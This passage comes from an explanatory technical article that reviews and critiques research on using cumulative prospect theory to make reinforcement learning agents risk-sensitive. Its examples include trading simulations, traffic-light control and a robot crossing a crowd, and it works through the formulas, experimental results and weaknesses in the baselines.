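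This rule can keep a trader out of a rising market. With λ = 2.25 and daily movements of the same size, the price would have to rise about 65 points over the 200 days before owning a share had a positive modified reward. If the trader received one reward at the end, a rise of about 4.6 points would be enough, because most of the daily gains and losses would cancel before λ applied. Economists call similar behavior in people myopic loss aversion. *Limited or Biased* (Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) explains that investors who receive market news too often tend to avoid riskier assets that may pay more in the long run.

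Liu and colleagues, at the bank J.P. Morgan, also trained a prospect-biased investor in a simulated stock exchange. They wanted to imitate people, not to make trading safer. The investor began each day with $10,000 and could place a small order every minute. For a gain or loss of x cents in a minute, it received

ln(1 + x) for a gain

−2.5 × ln(1 + |x|) for a loss

They also distorted the probabilities of the next states with the weighting curve from CPT. For comparison, they trained a pessimistic investor that received ordinary rewards but overestimated the probability of bad next states. They tested each investor on 100 simulated days.

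| Investor | Average daily profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $10.60 | $18.36 |
| Prospect-biased | $1.17 | $37.40 |
| Pessimistic | $1.74 | $5.62 |

The prospect-biased investor never made more than $30 in a day, but it had many losses of around $100. It earned less than half the ordinary investor's profit and took more risk. The pessimistic investor earned only slightly more than the prospect-biased one, but its results varied far less.

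Liu and colleagues attribute the large losses to risk-seeking. In a falling market, their investor bought more shares, which would pay off if the price recovered. The shape of the reward function suggests a more specific mechanism, in which the penalty for risk grows more slowly than the exposure. A position that wins or loses 100 cents a minute with equal probability has an average modified reward of −3.46. One that wins or loses 1,000 cents has an average of −5.18, so the penalty is only 1.5 times as large for ten times the exposure. If gains and losses were each scaled linearly, it would be ten times as large. But the experiment changed rewards and probabilities together, so it can't separate their effects.

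### PTanh and a prospect-theory critic

Patrick Adjei's doctoral thesis at Western University in Canada, *Safety Considerations In Complex Environments With Reinforcement Learning*, followed the robot-arm work with two methods based on prospect theory. One uses PTanh, a utility function with the prospect-theory shape. It reduced visits to states labelled unsafe, but only when Adjei set its margins properly, and stronger risk aversion brought diminishing returns. He also found that seeking risk throughout training was a poor strategy when the environment was even slightly random.

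One would expect diminishing returns if the utility acts as a penalty weight. Suppose a building has three hazards, each with an average penalty of 1 per trip, and avoiding them means giving up 1.5, 2 and 8 points of reward, respectively. Raising λ from 1 to 2.25 makes the first two worth avoiding. Raising it further to 7 has no effect, because the weighted penalty for the third hazard is still less than the 8 points given up to avoid it.

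The shape of the curve may also contribute. PTanh presumably takes its name from the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that flattens near −1 and +1. Tanh turns a reward of −3 into −0.995 and a reward of −30 into almost exactly −1. Unless the designer first scales the rewards down to the steep part of the curve, the agent has hardly any more reason to avoid a catastrophe than a moderate loss.

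Adjei's other method modifies TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions. According to *CTD4* (2024), this counteracts overestimation but leans towards underestimation. Adjei added a critic that weights gains and losses unequally and distorts probabilities as CPT does. He reports that the modified algorithm made safer decisions than risk-neutral algorithms and stabilised faster late in training.

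He demonstrated this method in environments with deterministic transitions, so it isn't clear what risk the critic was responding to. Unequal weights on rewards can have an effect without randomness, since a larger penalty changes the best policy even when the agent can predict everything. But with deterministic transitions, unequal weights on TD errors have no effect once the value estimates are exact, and probability weighting has no effect on an outcome that is certain.

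TD3 adds random noise to its actions while exploring, but this doesn't make the consequences of an action uncertain. In the version described in *Distributions as Actions* (2025), the agent stores the noisy action it took with the reward and next state that followed, so the critic learns from the true result of that action.

Noise added by the training algorithm could also matter. When TD3 predicts the value of the next state, it slightly alters the action it plans to take there, so its predictions can vary near the edge of a staircase even in a deterministic environment. A critic that gives more weight to bad outcomes would keep the robot further from the edge. But the size of that margin would depend on a training setting and might not match the errors of a real motor.

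The network's inaccuracy may also make actions look riskier than they are. Adjei found that calibrating the probability weighting prevented "excessive emphasis on early failures", which otherwise made the agent conservative. In a deterministic environment, an action that fails once will always fail in the same situation, so an early failure isn't due to chance. But a network trained on few examples may also underrate similar actions that are safe, so some of the agent's caution may reflect its inexperience.

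Adjei describes this method's safer decisions in terms of mean reward, which is weak evidence that loss aversion helped. No policy can have a higher mean reward than a perfectly trained risk-neutral agent's. If the CPT agent had a higher mean reward than the other algorithms, they had not yet found the best policy, and the new critic may have made learning easier. A useful control would be ordinary TD3 with every negative reward multiplied by λ, which would show how much a larger penalty achieves without the rest of CPT.

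Probability weighting can have more effect when returns vary between episodes, but the agent must then estimate how likely the extreme returns are. *CPT MARL*, which applies CPT to multi-agent actor-critic systems, identifies this as a difficulty because the estimates come from limited batches of experience and can be biased. The distorted objective can also destabilise policy updates.

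## Maximising the prospect-theory value of a whole episode

A designer can also apply CPT to the total return at the end of an episode, which avoids the problem of the robot that would not set out because of its battery penalties. But the agent then has to learn about the full distribution of its returns, and the usual step-by-step learning rules no longer work. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to train an agent this way. They aimed to make systems suit their users' preferences rather than to make them safer.

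### The formula

For a return R, the CPT value is

C(R) = ∫₀^∞ w₊( P[u₊(R) > z] ) dz − ∫₀^∞ w₋( P[u₋(R) > z] ) dz

The first integral covers gains and the second covers losses. With the standard human estimates and a reference point x₀, the terms are:

- u₊(R) = (R − x₀)^0.88 when R is above the reference point, and zero otherwise
- u₋(R) = 2.25 × (x₀ − R)^0.88 when R is below it, and zero otherwise
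- w₊ and w₋, the weighting curves, both of the form w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η), with η = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The integrals are a way of taking an average. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level z. For example, a quantity that equals 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise exceeds each level between 0 and 3 with probability 0.2, so the area is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. CPT distorts those probabilities before calculating the area.

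The expected return is a special case of this formula. If the weighting curves leave probabilities unchanged, the integrals are the ordinary averages of u₊ and u₋. If the reference point is also zero and the exponent and λ are both 1, these are the average gain and the average size of a loss, and their difference is the expected return.

When there are only a few possible returns, the formula becomes a sum. The weight on a loss is w₋ applied to the probability of doing that badly or worse, minus w₋ applied to the probability of doing strictly worse. Gains are weighted the same way, using the probabilities of doing that well or better and of doing strictly better. The route past the staircase returns 12 on 99% of trips and −100 on the other 1%. The gain gets a weight of 0.912 and the loss 0.040, so the CPT value is 0.912 × 8.91 − 0.040 × 129.5, or about 2.98. The long route, which always returns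 10, has a CPT value of 7.59.

Because the weights depend on rank, CPT inflates only the probabilities of extreme outcomes. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of twenty equally likely outcomes running from −10 to 180 in steps of 10. The 1979 version of prospect theory would inflate all twenty probabilities and could value the gamble above its average of 85. With the human estimates, CPT weights the top outcome at 13% instead of 5%, and an outcome of 100 at about 2.5%.

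### Estimating the value from sorted returns

An agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to estimate them by running episodes. Prashanth and colleagues run n episodes under one policy and sort the returns from worst to best. If the i-th worst return is a loss, its weight is

w₋(i/n) − w₋((i − 1)/n)

and a gain gets the corresponding weight, counted down from the best return. (Their printed formula gives each gain the weight of the next better one, a difference that disappears as n grows.) The estimate is the weighted sum of the u₊ values minus the weighted sum of the u₋ values.

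The weighting curve is steepest near zero, so the estimate depends heavily on how many disasters the sample contains. The robot has a 37% chance of never falling in 100 trips past the staircase. If it never falls, the estimated value is 8.91, and the stairs look better than the long route. With one fall the estimate is 2.98, and with two it is −0.32.

Prashanth and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value, but the steepness increases the number of samples their bound requires. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples for an ordinary average, while their bound requires nearly ten times as many with the human curve for gains.

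### Training traffic lights without a gradient

Q-learning can't maximise the CPT value of a return because that value has no Bellman equation. CPT applies a curved utility function to the episode's total return and gives each possible return a weight that depends on its rank among the others, so the value of an episode doesn't equal the next reward plus the value of what follows. Prashanth and colleagues therefore use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which adjusts the policy's parameters by trial and error.

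At each iteration, the algorithm chooses at random whether to nudge each parameter up (Δᵢ = +1) or down (Δᵢ = −1) by a small amount δ. It runs one batch of episodes with these nudges and another with every nudge reversed, and estimates the CPT value of each batch. Its estimate of the slope for parameter i is

(C_nudged − C_reversed) / (2δΔᵢ)

and it moves the parameter a small step uphill. Two batches are enough for any number of parameters, though the estimates get noisier as the number grows. The CPT estimates are also slightly biased, and dividing by a small δ magnifies the bias, so the batches have to grow as δ shrinks. Under those conditions the parameters converge to a point where no small change helps, which need not be the best policy.

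The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic lights. The controller observed the queue in each lane, the time since each light turned red and the delays on each path through the network, then chose which lights to turn green. The reference point was the delay on the same path under lights with fixed timings, so a shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss. They trained three controllers for 200 iterations each: one on average delay, one on the curved utilities without probability weighting, and one on the full CPT value. They then ran each controller in 100 simulations.

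The CPT controller had the highest CPT values, followed by the controller with utilities alone and then the one trained on average delay. The fixed lights scored −46.14. The ranking suggests that the training works, but the researchers compared all three controllers on CPT value, which only the CPT controller was trained to maximise. They didn't report the average or longest delays, so it isn't clear whether the longest delays got any shorter.

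### A policy gradient for the same objective

SPSA treats the agent as a black box, although the designer knows exactly how the parameters affect the probability of each action. Lepel and Barakat use that knowledge. The standard policy gradient method makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's return. Their theorem replaces the return R with an adjusted score φ(R):

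gradient = average over episodes of [ φ(R) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ after history hₜ, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest.

The proof starts with the gains. In a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, u₊(R) can take only finitely many values, 0 = y₀ < y₁ < … < y_K. The integral is therefore a staircase:

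gain part = Σₖ (yₖ − yₖ₋₁) × w₊(Pₖ)

where Pₖ is the probability that an episode reaches at least yₖ. The parameters affect only the Pₖ, so the chain rule gives

gradient of gain part = Σₖ (yₖ − yₖ₋₁) × w₊′(Pₖ) × ∇Pₖ

where w₊′ is the slope of the weighting curve.

The agent can estimate ∇Pₖ from experience without a model of the environment. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating the sum removes the environment's terms because they don't contain the policy's parameters. ∇Pₖ is therefore the average of Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) over all episodes, with those that fall short of yₖ counted as zero.

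Finally, Lepel and Barakat substitute this into the staircase and group the terms by episode. Each episode collects the steps up to its own value, each multiplied by the slope at that height:

φ₊(R) = ∫₀^{u₊(R)} w₊′( P[u₊(R′) > z] ) dz

R′ is the return of another episode under the same policy. The loss part has the same form, and φ(R) is the gain part minus the loss part. If the weighting curve is a straight line, its slope is 1 everywhere. If the utilities are also linear, λ is 1 and the reference point is zero, then φ(R) = R and the theorem gives the ordinary policy gradient.

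The slopes show which episodes the agent learns most from. On the human curve for losses, the slope is 2.6 at a loss level that only 1% of episodes exceed and 0.63 at one that half of them exceed.

To estimate φ, the algorithm runs n episodes and sorts their u₊ values as Y₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ Y₍ₙ₎, with Y₍₀₎ = 0. For an episode whose value v lies above k of them, the estimate is

Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) of w₊′((n − j)/n) × (Y₍ⱼ₊₁₎ − Y₍ⱼ₎), plus w₊′((n − k)/n) × (v − Y₍ₖ₎)

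The method does the same for losses, subtracts the result from the value for gains, and uses the difference as the episode's score. Sorting is the main extra work compared with ordinary policy gradient training. The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In tests on grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 squares, SPSA's results worsened as the grid grew, while the new method still performed well.

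The guarantees require a weighting curve whose slope changes gradually, but the human curve is infinitely steep at 0 and 1. Lepel and Barakat suggest cutting a small piece of width ε off each end and stretching the rest to fit. This makes the curve learnable but reduces caution. With ε = 0.01, a disaster with a 1% probability gets a weight of about 2.5% instead of 4%.

### What the agents learned

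In the simplest test, agents chose between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. An agent trained by the ordinary policy gradient took the gamble, which averages 2.5. The CPT agent took the sure 2, as did an agent trained with an exponential utility, a standard formula for risk aversion. When the signs were reversed, the choice was between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. The ordinary and exponential agents accepted the sure loss, while the CPT agent gambled.

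Lepel and Barakat present this as a success, because people show the same reversal and neither of the other methods reproduced it. The result is also a safety concern, because in the second problem the CPT agent chose the option whose average and worst case were both worse.

Another experiment put a rare prize on a 5 × 5 grid. One square paid 1,000,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise cost 1,000. The CPT agent was more willing to head for that square than the exponential agent, which the researchers attribute partly to the inflated probability of the prize. (The square is worth about +9,000 on average, so an agent maximising expected return would have a reason to go there too.)

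The best evidence that pessimistic weighting can make a policy more cautious comes from a simulated home with solar panels and a battery. Over 24 hours, the agent decided how much electricity to buy or sell. Prices peaked at around 4 p.m., but selling too much then could leave the battery empty at night and force the agent to buy at a higher price. Lepel and Barakat trained policies with neutral, pessimistic and optimistic weighting curves, then simulated each policy 10,000 times. The pessimistic policy kept more electricity in the battery, and its bad outcomes were the least severe. The optimistic policy did best in favourable outcomes, and the neutral policy had the highest average.

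However, the pessimistic curves in these experiments aren't human ones. The paper defines one that puts 55% of the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes when all the outcomes are gains. So the result supports giving bad episodes more weight, but has little bearing on whether an agent should imitate people.

Pessimism also made training harder. In a simulated city where the central roads were fast but prone to delays, the agent sometimes settled on a poor route before trying the alternatives. Lepel and Barakat added a bonus for varied actions and, on the larger grid, began with a few steps of risk-neutral training. These are small problems, and a robot crossing a crowd is a harder test for a deep network trained with CPT.

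### Random choices and a running total

An agent that maximises expected return never needs to choose at random, because mixing two actions gives an expected return between theirs. With CPT, a mixture can score higher than either action alone. In Lepel and Barakat's example, action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B gives 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. The weighting curve gives half of the weight to the best 10% of outcomes. Always choosing A scores 1 and always choosing B scores 1.08, but choosing B one time in five scores 1.19. That policy gets 1.5 in 10% of episodes, which make up the whole of the heavily weighted top 10%, and gets 0 in only another 10%.

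The randomness comes from the probability weighting, because with curved utilities alone, some deterministic policy is always optimal. In a related experiment repeated 100 times, the learned policies came closer to the ideal mixture as the batches grew, while agents trained on small batches gambled too often.

The best policy may also depend on rewards the agent has already collected. Suppose a robot has one decision left, between stopping now and taking an even chance of gaining or losing 50 points, and the reference point is zero. If it has 100 points so far, stopping scores 57.5 and the gamble 52.7, so it stops. If it has −100, stopping scores −129.5 and the gamble −122.4, so it gambles. If the robot's location and battery charge are the same in both cases, a policy based only on those can't stop in one case and gamble in the other.

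The agent doesn't have to remember the whole episode. The CPT value depends only on the distribution of final totals, and two histories that reach the same state at the same time with the same total have the same possible endings. Lepel and Barakat use this to replace any policy that relies on the full history with one that uses only the state, the time and the running total. For each combination of the three, the new policy chooses each action as often as the old policy did on average. If both policies have the same distribution of states and totals at one step, they also have it at the next, and so on to the end. Their final totals therefore have the same distribution, so the policies have the same CPT value.

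For a neural network, this means adding the running total to the input, along with the time if it isn't already there. Lepel and Barakat mostly used networks without this information, and these worked well enough in their small simulations. Leaving out the total can lower the score, but it also prevents the agent from becoming reckless because it is behind.

### Applying CPT at every step

Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, kept the Bellman equation by changing the objective. Their agent minimises costs, and the value of an action is the CPT value of the immediate cost plus the discounted value of what follows:

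Q(s, a) = CPT value of [ cost + γ × value of the next state ]

The agent can learn this with TD updates, and the researchers give conditions under which the estimates converge. But the formula distorts the same future cost again at each step back, so the result isn't the CPT value of the whole episode. Suppose every step costs exactly 1 forever and γ = 0.9. The ordinary discounted total is 10. Applying the exponent 0.88 at each step reduces it to about 3.5, even though the future is certain.

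Loss aversion would compound in the same way. If the agent also multiplied by λ = 2.25 at every step, it would value those costs at about 405. Ramasubramanian and colleagues left λ out and entered costs as positive numbers, which the formula treats as gains, so their experiments didn't give losses extra weight.

The experiments mainly tested the weighting of probabilities. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding obstacles, and each move had a 10% chance of taking it to a neighbouring square it hadn't intended. In the middle of the grid, it had a 3.3% chance of slipping into each unintended neighbour. The weighting curve they used counts a 3.3% chance of the worst outcome as about 11%, which gives the agent good reason to keep well away from obstacles.

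They compared ordinary Q-learning with two CPT methods: an actor-critic algorithm and a version of SARSA. SARSA is closely related to Q-learning but learns the value of the policy the agent is following. On a small grid with one obstacle, the CPT agents avoided the obstacle in almost all of 100 runs, sometimes by taking a longer route with a higher total penalty. The table gives the average number of visits per run to each of the four obstacles on a larger grid.

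| Obstacle (cost per visit) | CPT-SARSA | CPT-Actor-Critic | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10) | 0.01 | 1.87 | 29.82 |
| 2 (20) | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| 3 (30) | 0.03 | 1.42 | 4.55 |
| 4 (40) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences are large, but the baseline looks faulty. An agent that has learned to minimise cost shouldn't enter a cost-10 square about thirty times in one run. The CPT agents also had lower total costs on most runs, which suggests the Q-learning agent hadn't finished learning. The CPT methods had a training advantage too, because they sampled each action repeatedly from the same state before updating its value. They then continued from the sampled next state with the lowest estimated cost.

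Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT agents behaved more like a human user would. No people took part, so that remains a guess.

### Caution and gambling in one formula

CPT's probability weighting makes an agent cautious about rare disasters but also draws it towards rare prizes. Prashanth and colleagues argue that inflating small probabilities protects an agent from errors in its model. Their example compares a sure gain of 11 with a 0.1% chance of 10,000. A risk-neutral agent prefers the sure gain, but would switch to the gamble if the true probability were 0.2%. The standard CPT agent prefers the gamble in both cases. At 0.1%, it values the gamble at 47.9 and the sure gain at 8.2.

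The curve for losses causes a more serious problem. Suppose an agent must either lose 50 for certain or take an even chance of losing 105 or nothing. The gamble is worse on average, by 2.5 points, and its worst outcome is more than twice as bad. Yet with the reference point at zero and no probability weighting, the agent values the sure loss at −70.4 and the gamble at −67.6, so it gambles. Weighting makes the gamble look better still, at −61.4, because the human curve treats a 50% chance of a loss as about 45%. (A risk-neutral agent can also gamble near ruin, as Chen shows, but it does so when the gamble improves its long-run average.)

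Moving the reference point can reverse the choice without changing any outcome or probability:

| Reference point | Value of losing 50 for certain | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | −129.5 | −124.9 | gamble |
| 0 | −70.4 | −61.4 | gamble |
| −50 | 0 | −21.6 | sure loss |
| −105 | 34.0 | 25.3 | sure loss |

An agent that expects to lose 50 treats the sure loss as normal and tries to avoid losing another 55, while an agent that expects to lose nothing gambles to get back to zero.

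This mistake is easy to make. Many tasks have only penalties, such as −1 per second until a robot arrives. If the designer leaves the reference point at zero, every return is a loss, and the curve makes the agent seek risk throughout. If the designer adds a bonus of 200 for each completed episode, the same returns may all become gains, and the agent avoids risk. A risk-neutral agent would behave the same way in both versions, provided that it received the bonus however the episode ended.

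A reference point based on an existing system, like the fixed traffic lights, is less arbitrary, but the problem remains because the agent is most likely to gamble when it is doing worse than the old system. Lepel and Barakat expect designers to fit the reference point to each person, and give the example of an agent that recommends treatment for chronic pain. In their account, it would prescribe opioids when the pain was well above the patient's reference level, and move to other treatments as the risk of dependency grew. A conventional risk-averse agent would avoid opioids in most cases. Two patients with the same pain and the same risk of dependency could therefore get different drugs if they consider different levels of pain normal.

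Lepel and Barakat's results also provide a reply to this objection, because their method works with other utility functions and a designer can therefore keep the method and replace the human utility curve. The obvious change is to make the utility function linear for losses. Without probability weighting, the sure loss of 50 then scores −112.5 and the gamble −118.1, so the agent accepts the sure loss. But with human probability weighting, the gamble scores −107.3, and the agent gambles again.

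The designer therefore has to change the weighting as well, or curve the loss side of the utility function the other way, so that each further unit of loss counts for more than the last. An exponent of 1.2 is enough here, since the sure loss then scores −246 and the gamble −272, even with the human weights. CPT also allows separate weighting curves for gains and losses, so an agent can heavily overweight rare losses without overweighting rare prizes as much. If the designer removes the curved utilities and λ, only the weighting is left, and with suitable weights the CPT value becomes CVaR.

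## A robot crossing a crowd

In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) compared CPT with average reward and CVaR by training a simulated robot to cross a moving crowd. They trained a deep network of the same design for each objective, then tested all three on the same 5,000 crowds of ten pedestrians. The CPT robot reached its goal without a collision in 34.3% of the tests, the average-reward robot in 29.4% and the CVaR robot in 2.8%. The researchers attribute the CPT robot's lead to its different handling of risk, but some of the lead may come from how they set up the reward and the training.

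### Training in two stages

The network receives the last four greyscale images of the scene, so it can detect motion. It then chooses one of 33 actions: standing still, or moving in one of eight directions at one of four speeds up to 1 metre per second.

Markowitz and colleagues wanted to train the robot's network with SPSA, the method that Prashanth and colleagues used for traffic lights. But SPSA's estimates get noisier as the number of parameters grows. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the network has about 1.7 million parameters, which is too many to train from scratch this way.

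They therefore trained the network in two stages. In the first, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, to train the whole network to maximise expected reward until it stopped improving. In the second, they froze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal description of the scene into a choice of action. They reset that layer to random values and retrained it with SPSA for 1,500 updates, averaging several gradient estimates for each update. The last layer has about 17,000 parameters, or 1% of the total.

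The average-reward and CVaR agents went through the same second stage with the same amount of data. This is fair to all three objectives, but it weakens the baseline. The average-reward agent had to discard a final layer that PPO had already trained for nearly the same purpose, then relearn it by a much noisier method. The published test results don't include the original PPO agent, so they don't show whether the second stage improved on it at all. (A designer could now avoid the second stage by training the whole network on CPT value with Lepel and Barakat's policy gradient.)

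Freezing the lower layers may also have limited the two risk-sensitive agents. PPO had trained those layers to pick out what matters for average reward, so they may have dropped details that matter only in rare bad episodes.

### A reward with no collision penalty

The simulator, CrowdSim, comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*. Their robot received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for passing within 20 centimetres of someone. Markowitz and colleagues replaced this with a reward for progress and a penalty for time:

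return = 0.1 × metres of progress towards the goal − 0.02 × seconds taken

The goal was 10 metres from the start, so a straight run at full speed would give a return of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The new reward let the robot learn without first imitating demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues' robot had done. It also created a trade-off between speed and safety. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, hit a pedestrian or ran out of time.

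A collision carried no penalty of its own, but it ended the episode, so the robot lost the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. At 0.65 metres per second, the robot earns about 0.07 per metre after the time penalty. It loses about 0.62 if it collides one metre from the start but only 0.07 if it collides one metre from the goal, even though the pedestrian is hit just as hard. If the robot is stuck moving towards the goal at less than 0.2 metres per second, it loses reward every second, so a collision would improve its return.

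### A reference point that moves

The lack of a collision penalty caused a particular problem for CPT. A robot that hits someone after three seconds has a very small time penalty, so its return can look like a success compared with a fixed reference point that allows for a full-length trip.

Markowitz and colleagues dealt with this by making the reference point depend on how far the robot got:

reference point = 0.5 − 0.3 × (fraction of the route completed)

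The 0.5 is the reward for covering half the route, and the 0.3 is the penalty for taking 15 seconds to cover all of it. A robot that covers a third of the route is therefore allowed only a third of that time. The table uses invented episodes to compare this rule with a fixed reference point of 0.2, the formula's value for a completed trip.

| Episode | Return | Result with a fixed reference point | Result with the moving one |
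|---|---|---|---|
| Hits someone after 3 metres and 3 seconds | 0.24 | gain of 0.04 | loss of 0.17 |
| Hits someone after 8 metres and 12 seconds | 0.56 | gain of 0.36 | gain of 0.30 |
| Reaches the goal in 15 seconds | 0.70 | gain of 0.50 | gain of 0.50 |

The rule removes the reward for an early crash, but a late crash still counts as a gain. At the robots' usual speeds, crashes switch from losses to gains about halfway along the route, so the extra weight on losses applies almost only to collisions in the first half.

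The moving reference point also changes the task. Subtracting it from the return leaves

0.13 × metres of progress − 0.02 × seconds taken − 0.5

so a metre is worth 0.13 to the CPT agent and 0.10 to the average-reward agent, while a second costs both of them 0.02. That alone gives the CPT agent a reason to go more slowly if it gets further by doing so, before loss aversion or probability weighting has any effect. An average-reward agent that earned 0.13 per metre would have shown how much of the difference came from this change, but the experiment didn't include one.

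The paper doesn't state λ or the exponents of the utility curve either, so a designer can't tell from its results how heavily to weight losses.

### Slower movement and more progress

These are the results with ten pedestrians, the number the robots had trained with:

| Measure | CPT | Average reward | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 34.3% | 29.4% | 2.8% |
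| Mean return | 0.432 | 0.418 | 0.262 |
| Median return | 0.461 | 0.414 | 0.260 |
| 1% quantile of return | −0.085 | −0.172 | −0.029 |
| Mean progress (metres) | 6.63 | 6.23 | 4.35 |
| Mean time (seconds) | 11.52 | 10.26 | 8.61 |
| Mean speed towards the goal (metres per second) | 0.631 | 0.661 | 0.617 |

The CPT robot approached the goal about 5% more slowly than the average-reward robot and got 40 centimetres further on average. Its mean return was slightly higher because the extra distance added 0.040 and the extra 1.26 seconds subtracted 0.025. In workshop slides on the same experiment, Markowitz and colleagues describe the CPT robot as "more deliberate" and illustrate this with one episode in which it avoids an early crash and another in which it reaches the goal.

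They credit the utility curve. Compared with average reward, it penalises results just below the reference point more harshly and values the very best results slightly less. They think probability weighting played at most a small role. This explanation fits the figures, but the higher value of a metre would also fit them.

The CVaR robot had the best 1st percentile of the three, yet it failed to reach the goal in more than 97% of tests. It was trained to maximize the mean return of the worst quarter of episodes. Researchers more often use the worst 5%, but Markowitz and colleagues chose a quarter to improve performance over more of the distribution. The robot may have failed partly because its training stalled. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that concentrating on the worst returns can trap an agent at a poor policy.

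But the 1% quantile does not measure collisions here, because with this reward a return falls below zero only when the time penalty outweighs the progress. A robot that makes no net progress takes 8.6 seconds to reach −0.172. If it stood still and a pedestrian walked into it after one second, its return would be −0.02. A robot that did this in every episode would never reach the goal, but it would have a better 1% quantile than any of the three agents in the table.

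### A larger crowd

Markowitz and colleagues also tested the robots, without further training, among 11 to 15 pedestrians.

| Measure | CPT | Average reward | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 24.0% | 18.8% | 1.8% |
| Mean return | 0.375 | 0.358 | 0.239 |
| 1% quantile of return | −0.123 | −0.066 | −0.020 |
| Mean progress (metres) | 5.86 | 5.39 | 3.81 |
| Mean time (seconds) | 10.55 | 9.07 | 7.14 |

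The researchers write that the differences between the CPT and average-reward agents "were preserved". This is true of success, mean return, progress and time, but not of the 1% quantile, where CPT had been ahead by 0.087 and fell behind by 0.057 once a few more people joined the crowd. An engineer who chose CPT for its better worst outcomes would have lost that advantage.

The reversal doesn't show that the CPT robot had worse collisions. The average-reward robot's 1% quantile improved from −0.172 to −0.066 when the crowd grew, which would be odd if the quantile measured danger. The denser crowd probably ended that robot's wandering sooner, before the time penalty built up. The slower CPT robot lasted longer and lost more time in its worst episodes. The 1% quantile also depends on few episodes (about 50 in a test of 5,000), and the paper gives no error for it.

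### Beaten on its own objective

The CPT agent had a higher mean return than the risk-neutral agent, 0.432 compared with 0.418. As with Adjei's modified TD3, this can happen only if the risk-neutral agent's training is incomplete. The two networks have the same design, so the risk-neutral agent could have had the CPT agent's parameters and achieved the same mean return.

Chance in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the gap. Each mean has a standard error of 0.003, so the gap would be more than three times its standard error even if the two sets of episodes were independent. A difference in discounting can't explain it either, because the second stage maximised the undiscounted return of the full episode, which the test also measured.

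The gap of 0.014 is only the minimum by which the agent fell short. Nobody knows what the best average-reward policy for this robot looks like. It might weave through the crowd faster than either agent and hit more people, in which case CPT does favour a safer policy. But most of the reward comes from progress, and a robot makes more progress when it avoids collisions, so the best average-reward policy might well reach the goal more often than the CPT agent did.

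CPT may simply have been easier to train with. Its extra weight on early crashes could have given SPSA a clearer signal about which changes helped. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues argue in a follow-up study, *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022), that emphasising bad episodes keeps an agent's actions varied for longer, so it is less likely to settle early on a poor policy. Their argument concerns a direct policy gradient, and SPSA may behave differently. An objective that is easier to train with is still useful to an engineer, but that benefit could disappear with a better training algorithm, whereas a real difference in preferences would remain.

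Training the finished CPT agent further on average reward alone could separate the two explanations. If it sped up and hit more people while its mean return rose, the two objectives would favour different behaviour. If it stayed as careful or became more so, CPT would have been a better way to find a policy that average reward also favours.

### Errors between episodes and between training runs

Markowitz and colleagues report standard errors across 5,000 test episodes. These show how precisely the tests measure a trained agent, but not how much the agent would differ if it were retrained with different random seeds. The paper doesn't state how many times they trained each agent, so the comparison may rest on a single training run for each objective.

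That would be a serious weakness, because identical settings can produce quite different agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs on a simulated running robot that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the difference between the learning curves was statistically significant, and a careless reader could have thought they came from two different algorithms.

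The second stage of the crowd experiment is more subject to chance than usual because it starts from a random final layer and follows noisy estimates. In the slides, Markowitz and colleagues list "methods for making this learning more robust" among their current and future research. A gap of five percentage points in success is much larger than chance in the test episodes would produce, but repeating the training could easily change the success rate by that much.

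The omission is common. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of them. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting the distribution of results across all runs, which would show whether CPT wins consistently or only on a lucky run.

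### Why most crossings failed

The CPT robot failed to reach its goal in 65.7% of the tests with ten pedestrians and in 76% of those with the larger crowd. Markowitz and colleagues don't divide these failures into collisions and timeouts. They made the task hard so that differences between the objectives would show. The pedestrians couldn't see the robot and never stepped aside for it, and the robot had only images as input.

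Other robots have done far better, though in different conditions. Chen and colleagues also tested robots that the pedestrians couldn't see, but gave the robots each person's exact position and velocity. They trained several networks to maximise expected return, with the same penalty of 0.25 for a collision. One network, which considered the pedestrians one at a time, collided in 22% of 500 tests. Another, which learned how much attention to give each person, completed all 500 without a collision. Both networks had the same objective, so the whole improvement came from a better network. That improvement was several times larger than the one Markowitz and colleagues found when they replaced average reward with CPT.

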